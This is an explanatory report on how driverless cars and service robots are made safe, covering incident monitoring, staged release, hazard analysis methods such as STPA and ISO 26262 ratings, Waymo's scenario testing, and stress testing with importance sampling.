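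Incident reports also need to be read alongside mileage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examines a public database that records between zero and four driverless-car incidents a month, over a period when the deployed fleets grew roughly a hundredfold. This growth explains most of the pattern. Without mileage data, an analyst could mistake a growing fleet for worsening software, or miss a real decline in safety in a shrinking fleet.

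Triage means deciding which reports matter most. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo's engineers grade each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, its root cause, its effect on the rest of the system and whether it is new. Grading by possible harm is essential because a team that ranked reports by actual injuries would put some serious faults near the bottom. For example, a car that enters a closed lane while the crew happens to be on a break injures nobody, but it has the same fault as one that hits a worker.

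While engineers look for the cause, the company can shrink the ODD, perhaps by keeping cars off freeways at night. BMW's engineers suggest a team that works around the clock to review every time a car brings itself to a safe stop. If these stops cluster on one stretch of road, criteria written beforehand require the company to stop operating there. Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder for managers to argue for delaying the shutdown. The restriction must also cover the actual hazard. For example, routing cars around closures listed on a map would not protect a crew repairing a burst pipe if nobody had reported the work.

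Engineers then change the software, test it and send it to the fleet in stages. In November 2025 Waymo took 12 days to distribute a correction for cars that passed stopped school buses, according to a recall report published by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2025). During that period the company has to watch for new faults while some cars still have the old one. Monitoring should also supply new test cases for development, as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) recommends, so that a later version does not bring the fault back.

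Before expanding again, a company should compare what happened on the road with what it predicted. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) calls for monitoring that gives an early sign when cars behave differently from the system that passed its assessment. Engineers must also establish that a repair works on road closures other than the ones that exposed the fault. A company can take all these steps and still have the hazard. Waymo returned to freeways in June 2026 after a software recall over construction zones, but *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state barred it from freeways in November after "recurring incursions" into such zones.

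### With and without a supervisor

Most robotaxi companies first pay trained staff to supervise the cars, then remove the staff. In November 2026, Uber and the carmaker Lucid began driverless tests in San Francisco, using Nuro's system, before offering public rides, according to *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (Moon, 2026). Waymo can now make this change quickly on city streets. In July, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) reported the company's plan, and by early September the public could ride in three of the four, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

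Tesla has also sold driver assistance to ordinary motorists, who must supervise it themselves. It runs a separate robotaxi service, which it expanded in June, according to iTech Post's *Tesla Launches Larger Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Austin as Autonomous Vehicles Grow* (2026). Selling to motorists produces far more miles. If 100,000 owners each drive 30 freeway miles a day, together they will pass about 3,000 staffed closures daily. A layout found at one closure in 10,000 would then turn up every three or four days rather than once in 14 years.

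Miles driven under an owner's supervision are less informative, because an attentive owner intervenes just as a test driver does. Owners also stop paying attention to a system that is nearly always right. Professionals can lapse too, as when the operator of an Uber test car looked away from the road shortly before it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis that estimated, after adjustments, an 11 percent higher crash rate when one automation feature was switched on. Supervised driving is useful for collecting unusual scenes, but an immature system can still cause harm under supervision.

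Nobody is on board a driverless vehicle to intervene, so the developer has a strong reason to keep the fleet small at first. BMW's approach is intermediate, with a driver who takes over when needed. In the engineers' worked example, a traffic-jam system lets the driver look away but hands back control before a construction site. Because the driver then deals with the cones, the system learns very little about them.

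### Are road users test subjects?

Critics object that gradual release turns the public into test subjects. Schneier presents this objection in *AI vs. Human Drivers* with a comparison to medicine, where a company testing a cancer drug cannot avoid the rules on trials by pointing out that people would die of cancer anyway. He finds both sides compelling.

Supporters reply that human drivers also impose risks without consent, and that society accepts this so that new drivers can learn. Teenagers crash more often than experienced drivers, yet they can improve only by driving. American states commonly let them start with restrictions, such as limits on driving at night or carrying friends, and lift these later. Staged release treats driverless cars in much the same way, although a driverless car's faults, unlike a teenager's bad habits, can affect a whole fleet.

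That does not entitle a company to set its own terms. American rules allow some trials of emergency treatments on unconscious patients, who cannot consent, but the patients themselves must stand to benefit, researchers must consult the community, and an independent committee must monitor the results. A fleet that saved motorists but endangered road crews would fail that standard, even if it saved lives overall. Waymo's Safety Board is part of the company, so independent monitoring falls to regulators. They can do it only if they also learn about near misses, such as the cars that entered a closed lane and hit nobody.

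## Deriving hazards from the design

Many system-safety engineers think that a team can work out most of a machine's hazards before it moves. For example, a team can see without a crash or a prototype that a driverless car might stay in a lane closed by cones. The team needs a description of what the car will do and a systematic way to ask how each action could hurt somebody. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on STPA, say that analysts can find early in development the "unknown unknowns" that were once found only in operation. If they are right, a company has less to learn from gradual release than supporters of that approach expect. But much depends on the method. Older methods look for broken parts and can miss this hazard, because the car can stay in the closed lane with every part working.

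### Methods built around failures

Failure mode and effects analysis works upwards from the parts. Engineers list each way a component can fail, trace the effect on the whole car, and score the failure on severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores to set priorities. On the usual scales of one to ten, a forward camera that goes dark might score 9 × 2 × 1 = 18, with a low detection score because the car's self-checks would catch it at once. A lens that slowly fogs might score 9 × 4 × 7 = 252, so the team would deal with the fogging first.

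With a fault tree, engineers work in the opposite direction. They start with the event they fear, such as the car entering the closed lane, and trace the combinations of failures that could produce it. Suppose the car misses the cones only if its camera and its lidar, a laser scanner, both fail, and each fails on one approach in 10,000. If the failures are independent, they coincide on one approach in 100 million. But if road spray blinds both sensors on one approach in a million, the true rate is about a hundred times higher. The tree can include spray, but only if somebody thinks of it. Leveson and Thomas describe a manufacturer of lithium-ion aircraft batteries whose estimate proved badly wrong. It had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

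Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), engineers at the Chinese carmaker BYD, review both methods in *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA*. They conclude that failure mode analysis works well for single components but is poor at handling common causes and conflicts between systems. They consider fault trees poor at revealing unsuspected risks.

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) searches more broadly. It began in chemical plants, where engineers asked what would happen if the flow through each pipe were absent, too high, too low or reversed. Hawkins gives guide words for driving, grouped under perception, planning and action. For the row of cones, applying the perception word "no" gives a car that detects no cones, and "non-existent" gives one that detects a cone where there is none. A planning guide word gives a car that detects the cones but does not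 treat them as relevant. Under action, "too small" gives a car that steers left but not far enough. The lists grow quickly. Hawkins cites an analysis of a system that keeps a car centred in its lane, in which engineers applied seven guide words to 24 functions and recorded 113 hazardous malfunctions.

Hawkins reports that developers of automated driving most often adopt HAZOP or STPA, and that other techniques suggested in ISO 26262, such as brainstorming, checklists and failure mode analysis, have not proved particularly effective for automated driving. A HAZOP team can find some functional insufficiencies, but because it looks for departures from intended behaviour, it can miss hazards in situations the specification doesn't cover. For example, if the specification never covered rows of cones, a car driving between two cones would not count as a departure.

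Fault trees and failure mode analysis have a deeper problem with software. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers can only assign a probability to a failure that happens at random, such as a bearing wearing out. Software doesn't wear out, and an ordinary program given the same picture will make the same mistake every time.

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. When the lander's legs unfolded, their sensors briefly gave a false signal of touchdown. Engineers knew that this would happen, but nobody put it in the software requirements. The lander was probably lost because the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. An analyst checking the lander part by part would have found nothing broken.

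### STPA on the closed lane

STPA, which its handbook sets out in four steps, treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts first ask which commands could be dangerous, and when, then look for causes. A broken part is one of several possible causes.

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent. For the closed lane, these are injury or death, and damage to vehicles or equipment. They then list the hazards, meaning states of the whole car that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions:

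- H1: the car drives in a closed lane.
- H2: the car comes too close to another vehicle.
- H3: the car stops in a lane where traffic is moving fast.

STPA counts a failed camera, or software that cannot interpret cones, as a cause of H1, so neither belongs on this list. Leaving causes out at this stage keeps analysts from settling on one explanation too soon. H1 is a hazard even if the lane is empty, because in the worst case a crew is working there. Analysts derive a safety constraint by negating the hazard, which here means that the car must not drive in a closed lane. A second constraint is that a car that does enter a closed lane must detect this and stop before it reaches anybody.

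The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what information comes back. In *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, Yang, Di and colleagues divide a highway driving system into strategic, tactical and operational controllers. The simplified version below puts the company's staff at the top because a driverless car, unlike theirs, cannot ask a person on board to take over.

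| Controller | Commands | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet staff | Allow or forbid freeway trips | Weather, listed closures, reports from cars |
| Trip planner (strategic) | Choose a route, end a trip early | Limits of the ODD, closures on the route |
| Manoeuvre planner (tactical) | Change lane, slow down, stop | Cones, signs, people, gaps in traffic |
| Motion controller (operational) | Steer, brake, accelerate | Speed, position, grip |

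Each controller acts on a model of what it controls. The manoeuvre planner's model includes a record of which lanes are open and where the gaps are, and if that record is wrong, a sensible rule will produce a dangerous command. Yang and colleagues give the operational controller only one task, following the path it receives. If that path runs between two cones, a vehicle with working steering and brakes will follow it accurately.

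The drawing can reveal a gap before anyone writes any code, for example that fleet staff learn about closures only from a published list.

In the third step, analysts consider four ways each command could be unsafe. Giving the command may lead to a hazard, and so may not giving it. It may be given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or a sustained command may stop too soon or go on too long. The next table lists these cases for "change lane", with the planner as the controller. The car is travelling at 65 miles an hour and covers about 145 metres in the five seconds a lane change takes.

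| Type | Unsafe control action | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The planner does not command a change to the left when cones close the car's lane ahead and the left lane is clear (H1). | The planner must command the change whenever the car's lane is closed ahead and the left lane is clear. |
| Given | The planner commands a change to the left when another vehicle is alongside (H2). | The planner must not command a change into a space that another vehicle occupies or is about to enter. |
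| Given in the wrong direction | The planner commands a change to the right while the car is passing the closure (H1). | The planner must not command a change to the right until the closure has ended. |
| Too late | The planner commands a change to the left when the first cone is less than 145 metres away (H1, H2). | The planner must command the change at least 145 metres before the first cone, or slow the car first. |
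| Stopped too soon | The planner abandons the change when the car is halfway across and too close to the cones to stop (H1, H2). | Once the car can no longer stop before the cones, the planner must complete the change unless the left lane is blocked. |

Each entry names the controller, the command, the circumstances and the hazard. The circumstances must describe the actual state of the road, not the planner's record of it, because a mistaken record is a cause, and analysts cover causes in the next step. They keep an entry on the list even when the design includes a safeguard, such as automatic emergency braking, because the safeguard may fail.

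The table shows that changing lanes takes nearly twice the 75 metres needed for an emergency stop, so cameras chosen for stopping alone would have too short a range. It doesn't cover the case where the left lane is full and the car can't change lanes. The team therefore also has to analyse "slow down" and "stop", which can lead to H3 instead. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds a similar tension at a T-junction where a truck narrows the road, and lists both failing to swerve when there is a hazard and swerving when there is none.

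According to Leveson and Thomas, the four types provably cover every way a command can be unsafe. The proof does not cover the circumstances in which a command is unsafe. Analysts have to supply those themselves, so a team that has never seen a crew close two lanes at once will not write an entry for it.

The last step is to find out why an unsafe command might occur. Analysts take one entry and work backwards. Take the first row, in which the planner never commands the change:

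- The planner's computer crashes. The older methods would find this cause too.
- A rule is wrong. The planner's instruction to ignore litter also covers cones.
- Information is missing or late. Spray hides the cones until the car is 60 metres away.
- The information is correct but the software misinterprets it. The cameras detect all twelve cones, but nothing combines them into a line across the lane.
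- Another controller interferes. The trip planner has told the car to keep right for the next exit.

*Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) lists lighting, barrier recognition, road surface and weather among the factors that can cause automated driving to disengage near roadworks. Analysts could work through each in turn. They must also consider a correct command that the car fails to carry out, for example because it slides on loose gravel.

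Each cause leads to a design requirement or a test. If the cameras detect cones individually, the software must join them into a line. If the map shows the lane as open and the cameras show cones across it, the car should treat the lane as closed. Spray at 60 metres becomes a simulator test case.

Hawkins calls this step the most challenging part of STPA because there is no systematic method for it and analysts rely on their knowledge and experience. It also produces a lot of output. For the lane-centring system, analysts identified more than 1,000 separate causes of unsafe commands. Some researchers now want to use language models for part of the work, as in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025).

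STPA can also miss hazards that arise when several machines work together, because analysts examine one command at a time. Two driverless cars at the cones, for example, could each correctly give way to the other and both stop in fast traffic. Baumgart and Punnekkat, in a companion to Hawkins's guidance, applied STPA to driverless trucks that haul rock around a quarry. The trucks normally take orders from a fleet control system, but an operator can request remote control of any one of them. A first session produced 15 unsafe control actions. In one, fleet control releases a truck that no operator has requested, and the truck may then be moving with no controller connected to it. Baumgart and Punnekkat propose adding a model of each machine's state to check for deadlocks like the one between the cars.

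### Rating a hazard under ISO 26262

STPA does not show which hazards matter most. Carmakers commonly rank them using the three factors in ISO 26262, each divided into numbered classes. Severity runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for injuries where survival is uncertain or unlikely. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often a car is in the situation where the fault would matter, not how often the fault occurs. E4 means on almost every drive, and E3 means about once a month or more. Controllability runs from C0 to C3. At C2, at least 90 percent of drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm, and at C3 fewer could.

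Together the classes give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. Engineers must develop the system more rigorously at each higher level. The standard uses a table, but when none of the classes is zero, adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

The scheme covers malfunctions, so suppose a fault in the steering electronics stops the car from leaving its lane, and the car continues towards the crew at 65 miles an hour. Hitting a worker at that speed would probably be fatal, so the severity is S3. At the earlier rate, a car that drives 100 freeway miles a day will meet a staffed closure every ten days, so the exposure is E3. With an attentive driver, controllability might be C2, since the brakes still work and most people would use them. The three ratings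 add up to 8, which corresponds to ASIL B.

Without a driver, only the workers can act. A car at that speed covers 100 metres in about three and a half seconds, and some of the crew will have their backs to it. Controllability becomes C3, the total rises to 9, and the same steering fault now needs ASIL C. Automatic emergency braking would not lower the class, because controllability concerns what people can do. The braking counts as a safety measure, which engineers also have to develop to a suitable level.

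In a driverless car, most serious hazards are rated C3 for the same reason. Controllability then no longer helps engineers distinguish between them, so the ranking depends on severity and exposure.

ISO 26262 gives no rating to a car that misreads the cones when nothing is broken. Zhong and colleagues work around this by applying the three factors to the unsafe control actions from STPA, whether or not a fault causes them, so that they can concentrate on the causes of the worst ones. This is sensible, but exposure has to be rated with care. A strange cone layout that each car meets once in two years would fall into the lowest exposure class above zero, but a fleet of 2,000 cars would meet it nearly three times a day.

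### Robots in open surroundings

Unlike a freeway, a café has no lanes or traffic rules to limit what a robot may encounter. In 2011, researchers at Bristol Robotics Laboratory analysed a design for a robot waiter. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes six sessions in which they applied guide words such as "omission" and "late" to the robot's tasks. This revealed many internal errors, such as the arm hitting the bar or the gripper dropping a cup. But the harm from a collision depended on whether the robot hit a chair or a child, and the guide words did not prompt the researchers to consider what else might be in the room.

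The team distinguished mission tasks, such as delivering a drink, from non-mission tasks, such as getting safely past a toddler. They came to think that non-mission tasks may make up most of what an autonomous robot has to do. Designers of automatic trains avoid this problem by fencing off the track or keeping a human supervisor, but a robot waiter has neither a fenced-off path nor a supervisor.

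Their answer was environmental survey hazard analysis, in which analysts examine the robot's surroundings before its own faults. The table shows the three main categories, with some of the team's entries for a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. The last column applies the same categories to the freeway.

| Category | In a care home | Near a lane closure |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings, including ground, light and weather | Polished floors, mirrors, staircases | Spray, glare from work lights, fresh tarmac |
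| Objects, sorted by shape and whether they move | Cables, spilt water, wheelchairs | Cones, hoses, steel plates, parked trucks |
| Agents, meaning things that move with a purpose | Residents, visitors, pets, other robots | Workers, police officers, other driverless cars |

For each entry, analysts record how the robot should interact with it, how that could go wrong, what would follow and what might prevent it. The guide robot cannot climb stairs, and it might fail to notice a staircase and fall onto somebody. Suggested measures include a sensor that points at the floor, a gate at the top of the stairs and a warning to users. In the freeway example, one entry is a police officer, who may wave traffic into a coned-off lane to get it past a crash. The constraint that the car must never drive in a closed lane would then be wrong.

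The evidence for the method is thin. One trial lasted less than two hours, and the care-home list came from a student's brainstorming rather than a visit to one. Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, acknowledge that they have no proof the categories are complete. They had tried the method only on small or partial problems, mostly with people who were not safety specialists. Those people generally liked it, which suggests it is usable but not that it catches what other methods miss.

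Other methods for robots stay closer to the task. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applies guide words to diagrams of how a person and a robot work together, and reports that robot manufacturers use the method. Dogramadzi and colleagues had criticised an earlier study by Guiochet's group, of a robot that helps people stand up and walk, for recording no hazards from things unrelated to that task. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) starts with the robot and the place, including the ground, the space to move and the visibility. It also covers setup and repair, when a technician reaching into the robot's arm is in a different kind of danger from a passer-by.

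*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) proposes using the list of hazards to train the robot as well as to design it. Its example is a humanoid robot that puts things on tables in a kindergarten. The developers first list everything worth protecting, then the ways each could be exposed to harm, such as a child standing where a can might fall. They turn each exposure into a specific scenario, such as the robot leaving a can two centimetres from the edge of a table and a child bumping the table. Software then generates many simulated versions with different tables, cans and lighting, and labels each can as safe if it is more than ten centimetres from the edge. The developers train the robot's models on these scenes so that they detect the edge and override a bad placement.

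For the closed lane, the same process would produce thousands of pictures of cones that had fallen over or stood in heavy rain, which would help because such pictures are scarce. However, Odinokov and Yavorskiy report no experiments, and the labels are only as good as the rule behind them, which counts a heavy can 11 centimetres from the edge of a wobbly table as safe. If engineers also generate both the training scenes and the test scenes from the same list of hazards, any hazard they forgot will be missing from both, and the robot will pass without being tested on it.

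### Cars driven by a learned model

The worked analysis assumed a planner that engineers could examine separately from the cameras and the steering. Some newer cars do not have one. In an end-to-end system, developers train a neural network as a whole to turn sensor data into driving commands. Ordinary STPA treats such a network as a single controller, so analysts can say that it might fail to change lanes but have little information to explain why.

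*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) responds by extending the analysis back into development. It covers five stages: gathering information about roads and scenes, preparing data, training, verification and deployment. Developers' decisions count as control actions, so leaving something out of the training data can be an unsafe control action. The problems listed in a case study of a highway driving system include incomplete marking of temporary speed limits in construction zones and poor detection of small obstacles on the road. The paper traces the poor detection to too few examples in the training data, careless labelling, or a network design that picks up small objects badly. The remedies are a better network design and a dedicated set of examples with agreed labelling standards.

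The same reasoning works for the cones. A data team that collects only daytime closures has taken an unsafe control action months before the car reaches the freeway. A reviewer can catch this by counting the night scenes in the data, which is better than waiting for the car to make a mistake and doesn't require understanding the inside of the network.

Kou and colleagues studied a modular end-to-end system, which is trained as a whole but has separate parts for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. Their analysis uses the connections between these parts. A single undivided network has no such connections, so this kind of analysis can only be applied to the stages around it. The case study also concerns a car with a driver, and one of its protective measures is asking the driver to take over. Kou and colleagues say that older methods would have missed many of the hazards they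 list, but they did not measure this.

With an undivided network, engineers can still require the car to start its lane change at least 145 metres before the first cone. But there is no separate planner to give that rule to and no line of code in which to check it, so they have to test the car with real or simulated cones and measure how far from the first cone it starts to move over.

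## Searching for failures in simulation and on test tracks

Many engineers doubt that anyone can predict from its design how a modern driving system will behave. In *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on testing autonomous systems, Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues observe that the full range of behaviour becomes harder to understand as the systems and their surroundings grow more complex. On this view, the way to learn whether a driverless car will enter a lane closed by cones is to present it with thousands of closures, in a simulator or on a track.

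For small systems, mathematical proof is an alternative to searching for failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) explains that some methods can prove that a model never breaks a safety rule, because they account for every state it can reach. These methods have difficulty with large systems, so engineers often simplify the model or check only parts of it, and a proof about a simplified car may not hold for the real one. Testers usually treat the software as a black box instead, feeding it sensor data and observing what it does. This works as well for a single undivided neural network as for a conventional program, but a search that finds no failure does not prove that there is none.

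### From a described situation to a single run

A simulator can run the scenario "a car approaches a lane closed by cones" only once every cone has an exact position. Engineers add this detail in stages, using three levels of description from the German research project PEGASUS. Myers and Saigol apply these levels in a British scenario database intended for vehicle approval (*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, 2020).

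| Level | Closed lane |
|---|---|
| Functional: a description in words | Cones close the car's lane, and it must merge left. |
| Logical: a range for each parameter | Speed of 45–65 mph; cones 5–25 metres apart; light from full sun to unlit night; gaps of 20–100 metres between vehicles in the left lane |
| Concrete: one value for each parameter | 65 mph; cones 20 metres apart; unlit night; gaps of 40 metres |

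Testing every combination of ten values for each of four parameters takes 10,000 runs. Adding rainfall and the number of fallen cones raises the total to a million, or more than 8,000 hours of simulated driving at 30 seconds a run. Those runs cover one functional scenario, and each further parameter multiplies the total by ten.

Nobody can watch a million runs, so software has to judge them. Myers and Saigol propose that some rules should hold every time. Under one such rule, the car fails the whole assessment if it causes a collision when everybody else is behaving reasonably. Other behaviour is undesirable but sometimes right, such as braking hard enough to endanger the car behind. The software scores the severity of this behaviour in each run, and the assessor works out how often each severity would occur in service. If the car brakes dangerously hard at one closure in 1,000 and meets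 a closure every 15 hours of driving, it will do this once in 15,000 hours. A regulator can compare that rate with a limit.

### What coverage can mean

A claim that tests "cover" an ODD is meaningful only if the developer lists what the tests must include. For example, the list might contain every type of road, weather and light in the ODD, each of which must appear in at least one test. A stricter list would contain every pair of values, such as heavy rain with widely spaced cones. With the six parameters above, about 120 well-chosen runs can include every pair, but they would omit most combinations of three.

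Tests can also miss failures that occur between the values they sample. American lane markings repeat about every 12 metres, so cones at that spacing might line up with the painted dashes and cause errors in the software. Tests with cones 10 and 15 metres apart would not reveal this.

A developer cannot measure coverage as the share of all possible situations it has tested, because some of those situations are unknown. That share would also ignore how often cars encounter each situation.

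### Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the largest published programmes of scenario tests. The programme covers emergencies that another road user starts, such as a driver running a red light, and assumes that the car's own sensors and computers are working. Near a closed lane, it could include a worker stepping out from behind a truck, or a motorist swerving out of the lane at the last moment. It would not include the Waymo car itself driving between the cones, because no other road user starts that conflict. Waymo relies on other methods for such hazards, including hazard analysis and simulated trips that replay old recordings with new software.

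Engineers find scenarios by systematically combining terms for who is involved, where they start and finish, the type of road and the manoeuvre. They discard combinations that the ODD excludes or that cannot cause a conflict, such as two oncoming cars that both turn right. They then add complications such as low sun, a steep slope or a truck that hides a pedestrian. National crash records help them check that they have included every known type of crash. But these records omit some collisions and lack detail about the moments before impact, so Waymo also uses video of ordinary drivers and recordings from its own cars.

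For driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, the engineers started with scenarios from suburban Chandler, Arizona. They could leave out roundabouts but needed more scenes from crowded streets. Waymo's cars encountered groups of more than 20 pedestrians 50 times as often in San Francisco as in Chandler, so the engineers created scenarios in which somebody breaks out of a crowd into the car's path. They also added a scooter rider who suddenly leaves a crosswalk, and a pedestrian who jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

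Staff act out many of these scenes on a closed track while the car's sensors record them. They used STPA to design the procedure, which includes lines that nobody may cross and rehearsals in which only one participant moves at a time. Engineers can later change the positions and speeds in the recording to turn a safe encounter into an emergency. When a scene is too dangerous or impractical to stage, for example because it involves light rail, they simulate the sensor data too.

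Waymo compares its car with a simulated human driver called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". This driver is never drunk or distracted, a standard that no real driver meets all the time. Researchers fitted its response time to data on people who were watching the road when a conflict began:

response time = *a* + *b* × time the surprising event takes to develop.

With invented values of 0.4 seconds for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, the simulated driver responds in 0.65 seconds to a child whose dash into the road takes half a second to become clear, and in 1.4 seconds to a car that takes two seconds to drift across. Waymo can make the comparison stricter by lowering *a*, and it uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles. At 30 mph, cutting *a* by 0.2 seconds gives the simulated driver another 2.7 metres to brake.

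*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, calls Waymo's driver model, NIEON, pioneering because it swerves as well as brakes. Waymo simulates NIEON swerving left, swerving right and only braking, then keeps the best result, although a real driver would have to choose one. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, replacing the driver who was responding to someone else's action with NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent.

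To pass, Waymo's car must have no more collisions than NIEON, and no more events with a substantial risk of serious injury, in each of 35 groups of similar scenarios. It must also do at least as well as NIEON across all the vehicle scenarios combined, and across all the pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. A substantial risk means a 10 percent chance of serious injury for an adult pedestrian, but 1.5 percent for a child. Because the scenarios are grouped, excellent performance around cars cannot make up for poor performance around pedestrians.

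Comparing performance across groups of scenarios also addresses an objection from Myers and Saigol, who warn that a car required to beat a reference driver in every scenario might have to copy that driver's decisions. They also point out that someone has to verify the reference driver. Waymo developed both the car and NIEON, the simulated driver it has to match, so outside checks on NIEON matter.

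Each group of scenarios needs to be difficult enough to distinguish good driving from bad. To test this, engineers vary NIEON's response time and check whether its collision rate changes significantly. If it doesn't, they add scenarios to the group.

Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, about half of them with pedestrians or cyclists. The car met the criteria, but Kusano and colleagues do not say by what margin. When they ran the evaluation about ten times with the same software, the collision score usually changed by no more than 1.5 percent. Before each driverless launch, Waymo also repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with soft dummies to check that the simulator does not undercount collisions.

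In a separate check, Waymo compared its scenario database with 419 simulated collisions. These were based on supervised drives in which the test driver had taken over and another road user had started the conflict. The database did not cover 106 of the collisions, or 25 percent. In 46 of those, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in a way missing from the database. Waymo added the missing cases, but the result shows that a careful list can omit many cases even within a narrow class of emergencies.

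Passing the scenarios also does not give a crash rate, because they are not weighted by how often they occur. Collision counts can be misleading too. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release had more simulated collisions than the old one because it braked early instead of passing close by. Waymo considered the early braking more cautious and made no change.

Waymo keeps the scenario set largely fixed so that it can compare one release with the next. Engineers also use the set to test changes during development, so they risk gradually tuning the car to these scenarios.

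### Looking for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing uses a program to search for failures that nobody has listed. The program controls chance events around the car, such as wind moving a cone or a nearby driver speeding up. It chooses one disturbance at each step of the simulation and improves by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a numerical score.

Almost any car will crash if the search can do anything it likes. A driver alongside could swerve into it with no time to react, for instance. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the most *probable* sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Their score has three parts:

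- Each step adds the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so rare disturbances cost more.
- A run that ends in failure earns a large reward.
- A run that ends safely loses points according to how far it was from failure.

The distance term in the score lets the search improve before it has found any failure, because passing one metre from a cone scores better than passing ten metres away. The score also adds the natural logarithms of the events' probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose the car enters the closed lane when spray, a fallen cone and a van alongside coincide, each with an independent probability of one in ten. Their combined probability is one in 1,000, which contributes −6.9 to the score. If the car also enters the lane when a truck sheds its load over the cones, with a probability of one in 100,000, that event contributes −11.5. The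 search therefore favours the combination with the spray, which is also more urgent to fix because it is more likely.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and instructs them to climb or descend. They had only the compiled software, so they steered the simulation through its random number generator. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, starting from positions likely to cause trouble, and found near mid-air collisions in 18, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulation allowed for a pilot to respond, so a pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft from below.

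The search also found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. In some, all three received the same instruction to climb and converged without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, which suggests that the search can find genuine faults. Some failures, however, depended on pilots manoeuvring far more aggressively than they normally do. Where the search found nothing, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

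*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) applies the same approach to driving, where a failure can be a collision or a near miss. Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only one fails. A car company could use it to check whether an update that improves cone recognition has made the car worse at something else.

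Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) warn in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that such searches tend to converge on one failure. A search that keeps returning to the spray may never reveal that low sun causes the same mistake, and it does not show how probable failure is overall.

### Estimating a one-in-a-million failure

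Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a particular run *x* in ordinary traffic, and let *F*(*x*) be 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of failure, μ, is the sum over all possible runs:

μ = Σ *p*(*x*) × *F*(*x*).

The plain method, known as Monte Carlo sampling, draws *N* runs as often as they would occur in traffic and counts the failures. The typical relative error, meaning one standard deviation, is

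√((1 − μ) ÷ (μ*N*)).

If μ is one in a million, an error of 10 percent requires

*N* ≈ 1 ÷ (0.000001 × 0.1²) = 100 million runs.

Nearly all of them end safely and reveal little. Importance sampling makes failures more common, then corrects for having done so. Engineers draw runs from a different distribution *q*(*x*), called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

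μ = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*)] × *F*(*x*).

They can therefore sample from *q*, weight each failure by *p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*), and divide the total weight by the number of runs. The resulting estimate is correct on average if *q* can produce every failure that can occur.

Suppose that the car enters the closed lane only when heavy rain, a fallen cone and a failed work light coincide. Each has a probability of one in 100 and they are independent, so μ is one in a million. The engineers raise each probability to about 46 percent in the simulator, and the three now coincide in one run out of ten. Every failure has the same weight:

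0.000001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.00001.

In 900 runs the engineers would expect 90 failures, each with a weight of 0.00001, which gives an estimate of 90 × 0.00001 ÷ 900, or one in a million. Because the weights are equal, the error depends only on how many failures appear. It is √(0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 900)), or 10 percent. Without the weighted sampling, the engineers would need 100 million runs to get the same error.

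A perfect proposal distribution would produce only failures, in proportion to their normal probabilities, and a single run would give the exact probability of failure. But engineers could build one only if they already knew every failure and the total probability they were trying to estimate.

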